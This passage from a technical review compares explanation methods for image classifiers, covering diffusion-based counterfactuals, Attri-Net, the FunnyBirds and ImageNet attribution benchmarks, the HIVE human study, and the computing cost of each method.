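where $z_t$ is the current noisy image, $\mu$ is the diffusion model's estimate of a slightly cleaner one, $\Sigma$ is the variance of the random part and $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss. The clean picture is essential. When Jeanneret and colleagues applied the classifier directly to the noisy images, only 19.7% of labels flipped, compared with 97.9% for DiME. But producing a clean picture at every step takes about 1,800 runs of the diffusion model per explanation.

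DiME was tested on CelebA faces against DiVE, an earlier method that uses a different kind of generative model. DiVE was rerun with more search steps for the comparison. FID measures how far the statistics of the generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. A face recognition network checked whether the altered face still showed the same person, and another network counted how many of 40 attributes had changed.

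| Class changed | Method | Labels flipped (%) | FID | Same person (%) | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | DiVE | 92.0 | 36.8 | 73.4 | 4.63 |
| Smiling | DiME | 97.6 | 3.17 | 98.3 | 3.72 |
| Young | DiVE | 93.4 | 39.9 | 52.2 | 4.27 |
| Young | DiME | 98.9 | 4.15 | 95.3 | 3.13 |

The last column is the hardest to interpret. Jeanneret and colleagues note that a classifier may rely on several correlated attributes, and a method that reveals all of them will change more attributes than one that edits only the mouth. They therefore compared the correlations among the changed attributes with those in the dataset's labels. The total differences were similar, at 2.30 for DiME and 2.36 for DiVE.

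### DVCE: counterfactuals for ImageNet

DVCE, by Augustin and colleagues, extends this approach to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. It starts halfway through the noise process and estimates the clean image in a single step. It also rescales the gradients of the classification loss and the distance term to fixed lengths, so that one setting works for all images and classifiers.

Even with a diffusion model, the gradients of an ordinary classifier produced barely visible changes. DVCE therefore also uses the gradients of a second, adversarially robust classifier. If the two gradients differ by at most 30 degrees, DVCE follows the robust one. Otherwise, it follows the direction 30 degrees from the ordinary classifier's gradient towards the robust one. A small step in this direction still raises the target class's log-probability under the ordinary classifier at 87% of the fastest possible rate,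 since the cosine of 30 degrees is 0.87.

Twenty machine-learning researchers judged images that DVCE and two earlier methods generated for a robust classifier. They found meaningful features of the target class in 62.0% of DVCE's images, compared with 48.4% and 38.7% for the other methods. They rated only 34.7% of DVCE's images realistic, compared with 52.2% for the method that scored 38.7% on meaningful features. That method sometimes hardly altered the original photograph, so the result still looked realistic.

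DVCE's images also revealed several shortcuts. Turning another fish into a tench added human hands and faces, and turning one into a white shark added the bars of a diving cage. For the target "bee", the method drew flowers but no bee. For "tiger cat", it drew a tiger's face, and the training photographs for that class include tigers. Some shortcuts varied between classifiers. For "Granny Smith", text appeared in images made with the robust classifier but not with two newer networks.

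### What the generator adds or cannot draw

The main objection to these methods is that the generator may add details the classifier doesn't use. The diffusion model learned from the same photographs of anglers as the classifier, so it may have added hands to the tench only because the two often appear together in those photographs. BagNet, which has no generator, also recognised the tench by fingers, so the cue is probably real, but most counterfactuals don't have such independent support.

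A generator can affect the result even without guidance from the classifier. When Jeanneret and colleagues added noise to faces and removed it without using the classifier's gradient, 8.6% of the labels flipped. *Clarity* (2022), which also uses a generative model, warns that a badly trained one may introduce its own biases and that someone could deliberately train one to mislead.

Generators may also be unable to draw what the classifier relies on. The clearest example is the retinal classifier, where the GAN trained without the classifier drew only healthy retinas, so no change of coordinates could reveal the signs of disease. The same GAN would probably also have missed a camera fault if the classifier had been relying on one.

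DVCE's robust guide is another outside influence on the images. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) found that the gradients of the guide and the ordinary classifier were more than 60 degrees apart in 97.73% of comparisons, so the guide changed the direction at almost every step. The paper concludes that the changes cannot be attributed to the ordinary classifier alone. Augustin and colleagues had found that swapping one robust guide for another altered the images no more than a new random seed did, but this may only mean that robust classifiers resemble one another.

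Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, tested the guide's influence by explaining a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. They also asked other trained networks whether the altered images belonged to the target class. The table shows the share of images assigned to that class, in percent:

| Network explained | By that network | By other trained networks | By that network, no guide | By other trained networks, no guide |
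|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0 | 14–23 | 0 | 0–4 |
| ConvNeXt | 95 | 28–54 | 83 | 1–20 |

With the guide, DVCE put recognisable features of the target class into images meant to explain an untrained network. Without it, these features almost disappeared, but the images for ConvNeXt became mostly adversarial. Much of what makes DVCE's images meaningful therefore comes from the guide.

Väth and colleagues recommend discarding any image that the explained classifier doesn't assign to the target class. This would have removed every image for the random network but kept 95% of those for ConvNeXt, along with any features in them that came mainly from the guide.

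### Copying the classifier and planting a cue

Agreement among independent networks is also an imperfect test of faithfulness. Suppose one pelican classifier relies on water and the others rely on the beak. A counterfactual that changes only the water correctly explains the first classifier, but it won't affect the others, so it will look like an adversarial example.

Bender and colleagues avoid this problem by training a copy of the classifier being explained to imitate its outputs, starting from different random weights. The copy should also rely on water, but noise tailored to the original's exact weights should no longer work. They also planted a known shortcut by adding a copyright tag to CelebA photographs so that it correlated with smiling. To test whether the counterfactuals helped repair the classifier, they had a simulated expert who knew about the tag correct the labels of the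 altered images, then retrained the classifier on them.

They compared DiME with two other diffusion methods, ACE and FastDiME, and with their own method, SCE. FastDiME comes from *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023). For a ResNet-18 trained on the tagged faces, the results in percent were:

| Method | Labels flipped | Flips that also worked on the copy | Errors removed by retraining |
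|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 8.3 |
| ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 37.8 |
| SCE | 94.0 | 100 | 69.6 |

DiME flipped most of the labels, but nearly all of its changes seem to have been adversarial. On ordinary faces without the tag, 91% of its flips had worked on the copy, so good results on one classifier don't guarantee good results on another. DiME's results also show that a diffusion model alone doesn't prevent adversarial changes.

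SCE follows the gradients of a smoothed copy of the classifier, which has fewer of the small irregularities that adversarial changes exploit. After each step, it restores the original pixels in parts of the image to keep the change small, and it stops only when the original classifier's label changes. A second counterfactual for the same image must differ from the first, so SCE can reveal more than one cue.

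The test on the copy favours SCE somewhat, because SCE also works with a copy. The repair test doesn't have this bias, and SCE also did best there, though its lead was smaller on other tasks. SCE removed 30.9% of the errors of a vision transformer trained on the tagged faces. On tissue slides where the hospital predicted the diagnosis, it removed 22.0%, compared with 16.3% for FastDiME.

### Methods from 2026

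*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz et al., 2026) introduces DiDAE, which generates counterfactuals without gradient search. DiDAE extracts an image's features with a frozen backbone, moves them along one direction from a dictionary, and uses a diffusion model to generate an image from the result. Each direction in the dictionary ideally stands for one property. DiDAE is up to 2,000 times faster than earlier methods.

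DiDAE also ranks the directions by how often the redrawn image flips the real classifier. For a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, one of the top directions, automatically labelled "tracks", had 40 confirmed flips. The before-and-after images showed that the cue was more specifically a central view down a receding track. Retraining the classifier to rely less on this cue raised its average accuracy across groups with and without tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%.

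Checking each edit on the real classifier shows that the edit as a whole changes the label, but not which part of it is responsible. If a direction adds tracks and darkens the sky, either change could have caused the new label. DiDAE also cannot find a cue unless the dictionary contains a direction for it.

Two other methods mainly change how the image is generated. *MaskDiME* (2026) limits the edit to selected regions and avoids DiME's repeated full denoising. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that moves the pixels directly towards a chosen target class. Augustin and colleagues had used a diffusion model without class information, so that all features of the target class would have to come from the classifiers. A generator trained with class information could draw a convincing pelican without any guidance from the classifier.

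*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) does not use a classifier. It separates what healthy and diseased images have in common from what differs, then swaps only the differences. He and Gori present independence from a classifier's biases as an advantage. It is an advantage for studying a disease, but not for auditing a classifier, where the images should reveal those biases.

Some methods avoid a separate generator. One copies regions from a photograph of the target class, and researchers have also tested it on computer-drawn birds. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) masks parts of scans, observes how the classifier responds, and builds the altered image from the regions this identifies.

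### Attri-Net: counterfactuals inside the classifier

*Attri-Net* (Sun, Woerner and colleagues, 2024) makes the counterfactual image a part of the classifier's decision. It is designed for chest X-rays, which may show several findings at once. For an X-ray $x$ and each finding $c$, a generator produces a map $M_c(x)$ of the changes that would remove the finding, so the counterfactual image is $x + M_c(x)$. A discriminator trains the generator to make this image look like a real X-ray without the finding, and a penalty keeps the changes small.

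The classifier sees only the map. It averages the map over squares of 32 by 32 pixels, which gives a 10 by 10 grid $\bar M_c$, and computes

$$p(y_c\mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i,j} w^c_{ij}\,\bar M_c(x)_{ij}\Big),$$

where $w^c_{ij}$ are learned weights and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. Suppose that removing an enlarged heart changes two squares by −0.4 and −0.1, with weights of −5 and −2. They contribute 2.0 and 0.2, and the sum of 2.2 gives a probability of 90%.

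With this design, Attri-Net classified images almost as accurately as an ordinary ResNet-50. On the dataset CheXpert, its AUROC was 0.873, compared with 0.875 for the ResNet-50 and 0.866 for a B-cos network. Its maps located disease less well than those of the B-cos network: 21% of their content fell inside the radiologists' outlines, compared with 26% for B-cos. Training the generator to keep its changes within regions where the disease usually appears raised that share to 40% but lowered the AUROC to 0.848.

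Sun and colleagues also planted a shortcut by printing the text "CXR-ROOM1" on half of the X-rays with an enlarged heart. The text was clearly legible in the average map for that finding, and the brightest tenth of the map covered 74.7% of the text. When they trained the generator to stay within the centre of the image, this coverage fell to 0.2%.

Since the generator is part of the classifier, its biases are also the classifier's, and the map includes everything that the final step uses. But the generator is a deep network that takes the whole X-ray as input and is trained partly on the classification loss, so it could detect the printed text and respond by changing the heart area more strongly. The map would then show only the heart even though the text had influenced the prediction, much as a concept score can carry information that its name doesn't suggest. The fall to 0.2% shows that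 the map no longer highlights the text, but not that the model stopped using it. One could test this directly by adding the text to X-rays of healthy hearts and checking whether the prediction changes.

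## Testing the families on FunnyBirds and with human subjects

Explanations from different families are hard to compare because they take different forms. A heatmap gives every pixel a number, a prototype network shows pairs of matching patches, and a counterfactual shows a change that would alter the label. Deletion curves can rank two heatmaps of the same network, but across networks they also reflect how easily each network's confidence drops. Hesse and colleagues designed FunnyBirds, a benchmark of computer-drawn birds, to avoid both problems. It reduces each explanation to statements about five body parts and checks these against the effect of removing those parts.

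### Fifty species with removable parts

Every bird has a plain body with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. The designs for these parts allow 2,592 combinations, and Hesse and colleagues picked 50 at random as species. They rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds.

The researchers removed a random number of parts, from none to all five, from the birds in half of the training images, so that the networks were also trained on incomplete birds. A bird without a beak may fit several species, so during training every species that has all the remaining parts counts as correct.

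### From explanations to part scores

One function translates an explanation into an importance score for each part, and another lists the parts that count as important. For a heatmap, a part's importance is the sum of the values inside its outline, and the part counts as important if it holds at least $t$ percent of the map's total. For ProtoPNet, the benchmark fills each prototype's box with the prototype's similarity score times its weight, then adds up the boxes. A part counts as important if the boxes cover at least $t$ percent of it. The benchmark sets $t$ to the value that best balances naming too few parts against naming too many.

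The completeness score covers both of these errors. It uses three checks for missing parts:

- The explanation should name a set of parts that is enough to identify the species. If beak and tail are enough and the explanation names beak and wings, it scores 0.5.
- The label should stay the same when only the named parts remain.
- The label should change when the named parts disappear.

A fourth score, distractibility, is the share of unimportant parts and background objects that the explanation leaves out. A part or object is unimportant if removing it lowers the logit by less than 5%. Completeness is the average of distractibility and the mean of the other three scores.

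Correctness is the single-deletion score. If $PI(e_n)$ are the five importances from the explanation of image $x_n$, $S$ is the logit and $x_n^{-p}$ is the image without part $p$, then

$$SD = \frac12 + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho\Big(PI(e_n),\ \big\{S(x_n)-S(x_n^{-p})\big\}_p\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation and $N$ is the number of images. An explanation that swaps the two most important parts and also the two least important ones has $\rho = 1 - 6 \times 4/120 = 0.8$ and still scores 0.9. A random ranking averages 0.5.

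Contrastivity measures whether the explanation changes with the class. Suppose a bird shares its beak and tail with species A, and its wings and feet with species B. The explanation for A should give the beak and tail more importance than the explanation for B does, and the explanation for B should give the wings and feet more importance than the explanation for A does. The score is the fraction of these comparisons that the explanations satisfy.

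### Scores for 24 pairings

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 pairings of a network with an explanation method. The table shows 11 of them, with the mean of the three scores in the last column.

| Explanation | Network | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Chefer and colleagues | ViT-Base | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
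| Grad-CAM | VGG-16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Integrated Gradients | VGG-16 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| B-cos | modified ResNet-50 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| RISE | ViT-Base | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Rollout | ViT-Base | 0.81 | 0.76 | – | 0.52 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
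| LIME | ResNet-50 | 0.86 | – | – | 0.29 |

BagNet came first, and Chefer and colleagues' method came second, tied with Grad-CAM on VGG-16 after rounding. The B-cos network scored higher than every post-hoc method applied to the ordinary ResNet-50, but its lead in the mean score was 0.01, hardly more than the 0.008 difference between two training runs of a ResNet-50 with Integrated Gradients. The B-cos network's lead in correctness, 0.69 against 0.59, is more convincing. The choice of network mattered about as much as the choice of explanation method, since Grad-CAM's mean score was 0.86 on VGG-16 but 0.66 on the transformer.

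Correctness was the weakest point throughout. The best score, 0.79 for RISE on the transformer, corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.58. BagNet reached 0.52 on that scale, even though its heatmap adds up exactly to the logit. The conversion may partly explain this low score. A BagNet value describes a square of 33 by 33 pixels, but the benchmark counts only values drawn inside a part's slightly widened outline. A square centred just outside the outline of a small eye may therefore contain the eye without counting towards it.

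The dashes mark scores that Hesse and colleagues considered undefined and counted as zero in the mean. This seems unfair to LIME, because the benchmark treats its output as a yes-or-no map when its coefficients could have supplied the importances. Rollout's zero is easier to justify, because Rollout gives the same map for every class and so would fail every comparison in the contrastivity test.

### An error in ProtoPNet's score

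ProtoPNet's correctness of 0.24 corresponds to a rank correlation of −0.52, which would mean that the parts it ranked highest tended to matter least. An uninformative explanation would give a correlation near zero. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, traced the low score to an error in the benchmark's published code. Correcting the error raised correctness to 0.75 and contrastivity from 0.46 to 0.56.

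They also objected to the boxes. In one example, a prototype's box covered almost the whole bird and gave the eyes an importance of 333, although the similarity map gave them none. When they used the similarity maps directly, as the benchmark does with heatmaps, correctness rose to 0.83, higher than for any pairing in the original study. Contrastivity rose to 0.64, and completeness hardly changed. The mean of the three scores is 0.69 with corrected boxes and 0.74 with similarity maps, compared with the published 0.48.

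This doesn't make ProtoPNet reliably faithful. In networks that Opłatek and colleagues trained themselves, correctness was 0.73 with a ResNet-50 backbone but only 0.48 with VGG-19 and 0.49 with DenseNet-169, about the same as a random ranking. A ProtoPNet built on a transformer also did poorly in the isolation test on real photographs. However, the correction shows that ProtoPNet's published scores are weak evidence about prototypes as a family.

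The conversion also limits which families can be tested. Hesse and colleagues didn't test concept bottlenecks, rules or sentences. A rule such as "red beak and striped tail" could list the important parts but not rank them. A sentence might mention the same parts yet have no connection to the decision. The deletion checks could detect that, but someone would first have to match the sentence's words to parts.

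### Mismatched prototypes

Hesse and colleagues also checked whether explanations would make sense to a person. For ProtoPNet, they compared 1,000 patches from test images with the prototypes the network had matched them to. Only 510 patches shared a body part with their prototype. Of the test patches, 26.3% touched no part, and 18.5% contained four or five parts. A user would often see a beak presented as similar to a wing or a piece of background.

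These counts don't use the faulty importance scores, but they rely on the boxes, which can miss the evidence. They therefore show that the displayed comparison is often unhelpful, but only indirectly support the claim that the network compares unrelated things.

### Counterfactuals made by swapping features

FunnyBirds has a similar check for a method from Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*. It explains why a bird is a crested auklet and not, for example, a red-faced cormorant by copying features from a photograph of a cormorant. If $F$ and $F'$ are the feature maps of the two photographs, the altered map is

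$$F^* = (1-a)\circ F + a \circ PF',$$

where $a$ is 1 at the locations to replace and 0 elsewhere, $P$ rearranges the cormorant's features so that any location can fill any other, and $\circ$ multiplies location by location. With a 7 by 7 map there are $49 \times 49 = 2{,}401$ possible single swaps. The method tries them all, keeps the one that most raises the cormorant's probability, and repeats this until the label changes.

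On CUB-200 with a VGG-16, this took 7.4 swaps on average for a random second species and 5.3 for a similar one. The swapped locations lay inside the bird 97% of the time, but near the same body part in both birds only 20% of the time. One explanation replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs.

On FunnyBirds, Hesse and colleagues counted swaps that didn't involve the same part in both images. For two birds in the same pose that differed in a single part, they found 1.65 such swaps on average, although exchanging that one part should have been enough. For birds that differed in about four parts, the average was 2.75.

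A strange swap can still be faithful, because the label does change when the network receives the altered features. If the features at the foot also carry information about the rest of the bird, as the work on metonymy found for transformers, replacing a head with a foot may reveal something true about the network. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) allows swaps only between matching parts, which made its explanations 27% more consistent in this respect. These explanations are easier to understand, but the restriction could hide how the network mixes information from different parts.

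### The same test on ImageNet

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) tested attributions on real photographs in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, dividing ImageNet pictures into 16 squares and removing one at a time. They first fine-tuned each network on a set of images, half of which had one random square missing, so that its training included such gaps. The score is the rank correlation between each square's attribution and the fall in the logit when that square is removed. The correlation is not rescaled, so a random ranking averages 0.

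BagNet scored 0.797, B-cos 0.314 and the best post-hoc method on a ResNet-50 0.255. BagNet's lead was much larger than on FunnyBirds. This fits BagNet's design, because removing a square changes only the scores of patches that overlap it. After fine-tuning, BagNet labelled 68.4% of images correctly, compared with 76.9% for the ResNet-50. Networks in the study with higher accuracy generally had lower attribution scores. On the vision transformer, Chefer and colleagues' method tied for first with a version of Integrated Gradients.

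The study also compared four tests on a ResNet-50. Higher is better in every column, but only the order within a column is meaningful.

| Method | Gradual deletion | One square, no fine-tuning | One square, fine-tuned | FunnyBirds correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 | 0.555 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 | 0.576 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 | 0.587 |
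| Integrated Gradients, noise baseline | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 | 0.562 |

Grad-CAM ranked first in both tests on networks that had not been trained on images with missing regions, but Integrated Gradients overtook it after fine-tuning. The ranking of heatmap methods therefore depends heavily on the test, but BagNet led in both benchmarks that prepared the networks for missing regions.

### How the removal method changes the ranking

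In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) varied only what replaces the removed pixels. They used 11 replacements, including black, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels, and compared more than a dozen attribution methods on a ResNet-50. The methods' deletion ranking changed considerably from one replacement to another, and a vision transformer showed the same instability.

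A linear model shows why this can happen even without strange inputs. Take a score of $3x_1 + x_2$ and an image with $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 0.9$. Setting a pixel to zero lowers the score by 0.3 for $x_1$ and 0.9 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ should rank first, as it does with Integrated Gradients and occlusion. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the score by an average of 1.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ should rank first, as it does with plain gradients. (The paper's proof concludes that plain gradients give the lowest deletion score in this case, but it has the order reversed, because positive noise raises the score. The best order still depends on the replacement.) Both rankings are valid, but the first measures the effect of making a pixel black and the second measures the effect of disturbing it.

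The insertion test looked more stable on the ResNet-50 because about 80% of its score came from images very unlike those the network was trained on. It therefore mostly gave high scores to methods that quickly made the picture look normal again. Picard and colleagues found that replacements which removed more information tended to produce stranger images. They proposed replacing pixels with those of an artificial picture, optimised so that the network's last features are all close to zero. This gave a better balance between removing information and keeping images normal, but that doesn't by itself prove the resulting ranking is right.

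Fine-tuning seems to reduce the problem. In the 2024 benchmark by Hesse and colleagues, replacing squares with black, noise or blur produced nearly the same ranking, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 between the black version and the other two. But the network being explained is then slightly different from the original. Its probabilities for the correct class differed from the original's by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16.

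The choice of removal method doesn't always change which explanation methods rank highest. In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout took the top two places with all four removal methods, though their order varied. They did well partly because their maps were specific to the class being explained. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than ordinary rollout's 0.413. Comparisons between class-specific and class-blind maps therefore partly measure the benefit of class information.

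### Whether newer tests confirm the 2023 order

Tests from 2025 and 2026 only partly confirm the original FunnyBirds ranking, because most of them compare heatmaps with one another. Integrated Gradients had the best average among the general post-hoc methods on FunnyBirds, but *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, finds that it often ranks low in removal tests, while occlusion usually does well. One likely reason is that FunnyBirds sums attributions over a whole part, which averages out noise between neighbouring pixels. A test that removes single pixels in order of attribution is more sensitive to that noise.

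An interpretable design doesn't guarantee better results either. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) compared the built-in maps of a new convolutional network with Grad-CAM, RISE and occlusion on 100 ImageNet classes. When the researchers removed up to a fifth of the pixels, RISE and occlusion did best. The built-in maps beat occlusion only after more than 60% were gone.

*FunnyNodules* (2025) comes closest to a new comparison across families. It applies the idea of FunnyBirds to artificial medical images and includes prototype networks, but it uses unoptimised models and doesn't present its results as a ranking. *ConEx* (2026) and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) use the original FunnyBirds scores to evaluate new heatmap methods. *Does Explainability Transfer?* benchmarks 13 attribution methods and also leaves out the other forms of explanation.

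Some researchers now account for the uncertainty about removal by testing with more than one replacement. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-coloured and blurred replacements. *MambaLIFT* (2026) uses the average colour in its main test and repeats the test with blur, and its method beats Integrated Gradients both times. Reporting the results separately is more informative than averaging them, because an average can hide that a method wins with one replacement and loses with another.

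### HIVE: four explanations in front of people

FunnyBirds measures how well an explanation matches the network, but not whether it helps people. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this in *HIVE* with 950 people, in 19 online studies of 50 each. They compared Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on CUB-200, and hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

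In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible species and picked the one they thought was correct, so guessing would give 25%. The results in percent were:

| Explanation | Accepted right predictions | Accepted wrong predictions | Picked the correct species, model right | Picked the correct species, model wrong |
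|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 26.4 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 | 32.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 | – |

With every method, participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions, although ProtoPNet's 53.6% is within the margin of error of 50%. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even when the model is wrong. The study doesn't measure how much trust the explanations add, because no group judged predictions without one. Such a group would have had no basis for judging, since the species names were hidden.

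Grad-CAM's usefulness depended on the task. Its maps helped people find the correct species when the model was right, but not when it was wrong. When participants were asked instead which species the model had chosen, they answered correctly in 53.6% of the cases where it was wrong. They could often recognise the model's choice from the maps, but couldn't tell whether it was correct. BagNet, the winner on FunnyBirds, did worse on this second task. Even faithful maps are of limited use if those for four similar birds look nearly the same. Participants identified BagNet's choice in only 50.4% of cases when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, although the choice is always the species whose heatmap contains the most evidence.

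For prototypes, participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's similarity scores and no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's either. This agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that patches close in feature space need not look similar.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE changed the explanations it tested. HIVE hid ProtoPNet's similarity scores and asked for fine-grained ratings, which people give inconsistently. Kim and colleagues had simplified the displays because pilot participants found the full versions overwhelming. For ProtoTree, for example, they showed participants the model's earlier decisions and left them only the last two. HIVE's results therefore apply to simplified prototype explanations, but the need to simplify them is also a drawback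 for ordinary users.

Explanations may be more useful for teaching. Goyal and colleagues taught 26 graduate students to tell pairs of bird species apart, giving them feedback after each mistake. When later classifying test images unaided, students who had seen feature-swap counterfactuals were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps and 71.1% for those told only that they were wrong. The advantage over no explanation was significant only at the 87% confidence level, and the advantage over Grad-CAM only at 51%, so it remains unclear whether counterfactuals teach better than heatmaps.

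## What each kind of explanation costs to compute

Explaining an image classifier can require training beyond that of an ordinary classifier, computing time, and human annotations that an ordinary classifier doesn't need, such as the wing colour of each bird. Developers do the extra training once, but the computing time recurs with every image. Post-hoc methods usually need only computing time for each explanation. Models that are interpretable by design often add little to the time of a prediction, but developers have to train them and sometimes annotate the data.

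### Passes through the network

Running time depends on the hardware, so the number of passes through the network is a more consistent measure. A forward pass computes the logits, and a backward pass computes gradients. The backward pass takes roughly as long as the forward pass, or about twice as long in training, when the weights need gradients too.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM need one forward and one backward pass. Rollout needs only the forward pass, because it multiplies attention matrices already computed for the prediction. AttnLRP needs one forward pass and one modified backward pass. Integrated Gradients needs one forward and one backward pass for each step along its path. SmoothGrad, which averages plain gradients over noisy copies of the image, needs one of each per copy.

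Occlusion, RISE and LIME need no backward passes but many forward ones. If a square $w$ pixels wide moves in steps of $s$ across a picture 224 pixels wide, occlusion takes

$$\left(\frac{224-w}{s}+1\right)^2$$

passes. A 16-pixel square moving 8 pixels at a time takes $27^2 = 729$, and halving the step raises this to 2,809. RISE takes one pass per mask, so 4,000 or 8,000 in its original settings.

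BagNet, ProtoPNet and concept bottleneck models produce their explanations in the same forward pass as the label. A B-cos network also needs a backward pass, with the cosine factors held constant, to obtain the weights for one class.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

*Does Explainability Transfer?*, a benchmark from August 2026, timed 13 attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It used a ResNet-50 and seven transformers, some of them partly convolutional. The last column below gives the share of images in which the brightest point of the attribution map fell inside a box around the object, averaged over the networks.

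| Method | Time per image (ms) | Brightest point in box |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 20.9 | 0.87 |
| Input×Gradient (gradient times pixel value) | 22.1 | 0.71 |
| Grad-CAM++ (a Grad-CAM variant) | 24.0 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 26.5 | 0.88 |
| Plain gradients | 31.9 | 0.71 |
| GradientSHAP (gradients from random baselines) | 32.7 | 0.79 |
| VarGrad (variance of SmoothGrad's gradients) | 40.4 | 0.84 |
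| Rollout, ViT-Base only | 41.0 | 0.64 |
| AttnLRP, ViT-Base only | 57.4 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients | 479.6 | 0.77 |
| RISE | 669.9 | 0.78 |
| LIME | 1,488.1 | 0.87 |
| Occlusion | 11,011.1 | 0.84 |

Small differences in the time column must come from something in the timing procedure, so they can't be used to rank the methods. SmoothGrad computes many gradients, yet it was timed as faster than a single plain gradient. Input×Gradient took 10 ms less than plain gradients, even though it does the same work plus one multiplication.

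How the slow methods rank also depends on their settings, and the benchmark doesn't report how many masks, path steps or altered images it used. With 8,000 masks, RISE's 0.67 seconds would mean about 12,000 forward passes per second, so the benchmark probably used far fewer. The fast methods took under 60 ms and the slow ones about half a second or more, a gap large enough to trust.

### What the extra time buys

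Occlusion took about 400 times as long as Grad-CAM and hit the box slightly less often. LIME took 56 times as long and did about as well as Grad-CAM. But the test is lenient, because the boxes cover 59% of the picture on average and a random point lands inside one 61% of the time.

A stricter score measures how much of a map's total lies within the object's exact outline. A random map scores 0.18, and no method scored above 0.60 on any network. On Swin, Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 in the box test but only 0.51 on this measure. The benchmark computed the stricter score for only six methods, all of them fast, so the finding that slow methods don't localise better is based on the more lenient box test.

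Grad-CAM isn't a safe default for every network. On the larger EfficientViT it scored 55%, which is worse than choosing a random point. The slower methods LIME and occlusion reached 90% and 88% there, but SmoothGrad, which is fast like Grad-CAM, reached 92%, so a slower method wasn't needed. Method rankings on different networks had an average correlation of only 0.35, so a ranking measured on a ResNet-50 is a poor guide to how the methods will rank on a transformer.

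The benchmark measured faithfulness separately. It removed 224 random pixels at a time, 20 times per image, and correlated the attribution of the removed pixels with the change in the output. The average correlations lay between −0.07 and 0.09, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57).

This doesn't show that the methods are equally faithful. Each removal affected only 0.4% of the picture, so the output probably changed very little. For 20 pairs of unrelated numbers, chance gives correlations with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{19} = 0.23$. The benchmark found 0.22 to 0.25 for single images, so the scores look like pure noise. A second removal measure came closer to separating the methods, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for the five measures tested (p = 0.055).

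RISE's many passes did help its stability, for which it had the best average rank. Its maps changed little when the image changed slightly. LIME also runs the network many times but was among the least stable, so many passes don't guarantee stability.

Adding a second network to an explanation method can also waste computation. Some recent versions of Integrated Gradients replace the black baseline and straight path with ones from a generative model. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, tested the two changes separately on three datasets and two classifiers. Straightening the generated paths while keeping their endpoints left the attributions as good or better. A straight path from random noise, with no generator, matched or beat the generative versions in deletion and insertion tests.

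Averaging over several noise baselines ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures. With 16 baselines, it takes up to 16 times as many passes as a single path but still needs no second model.

### Training B-cos networks

Böhle and colleagues found that B-cos units increased training and prediction time by up to 60% compared with ordinary networks of the same size. They expected better software to reduce this. The extra prediction time applies even when no one asks for an explanation.

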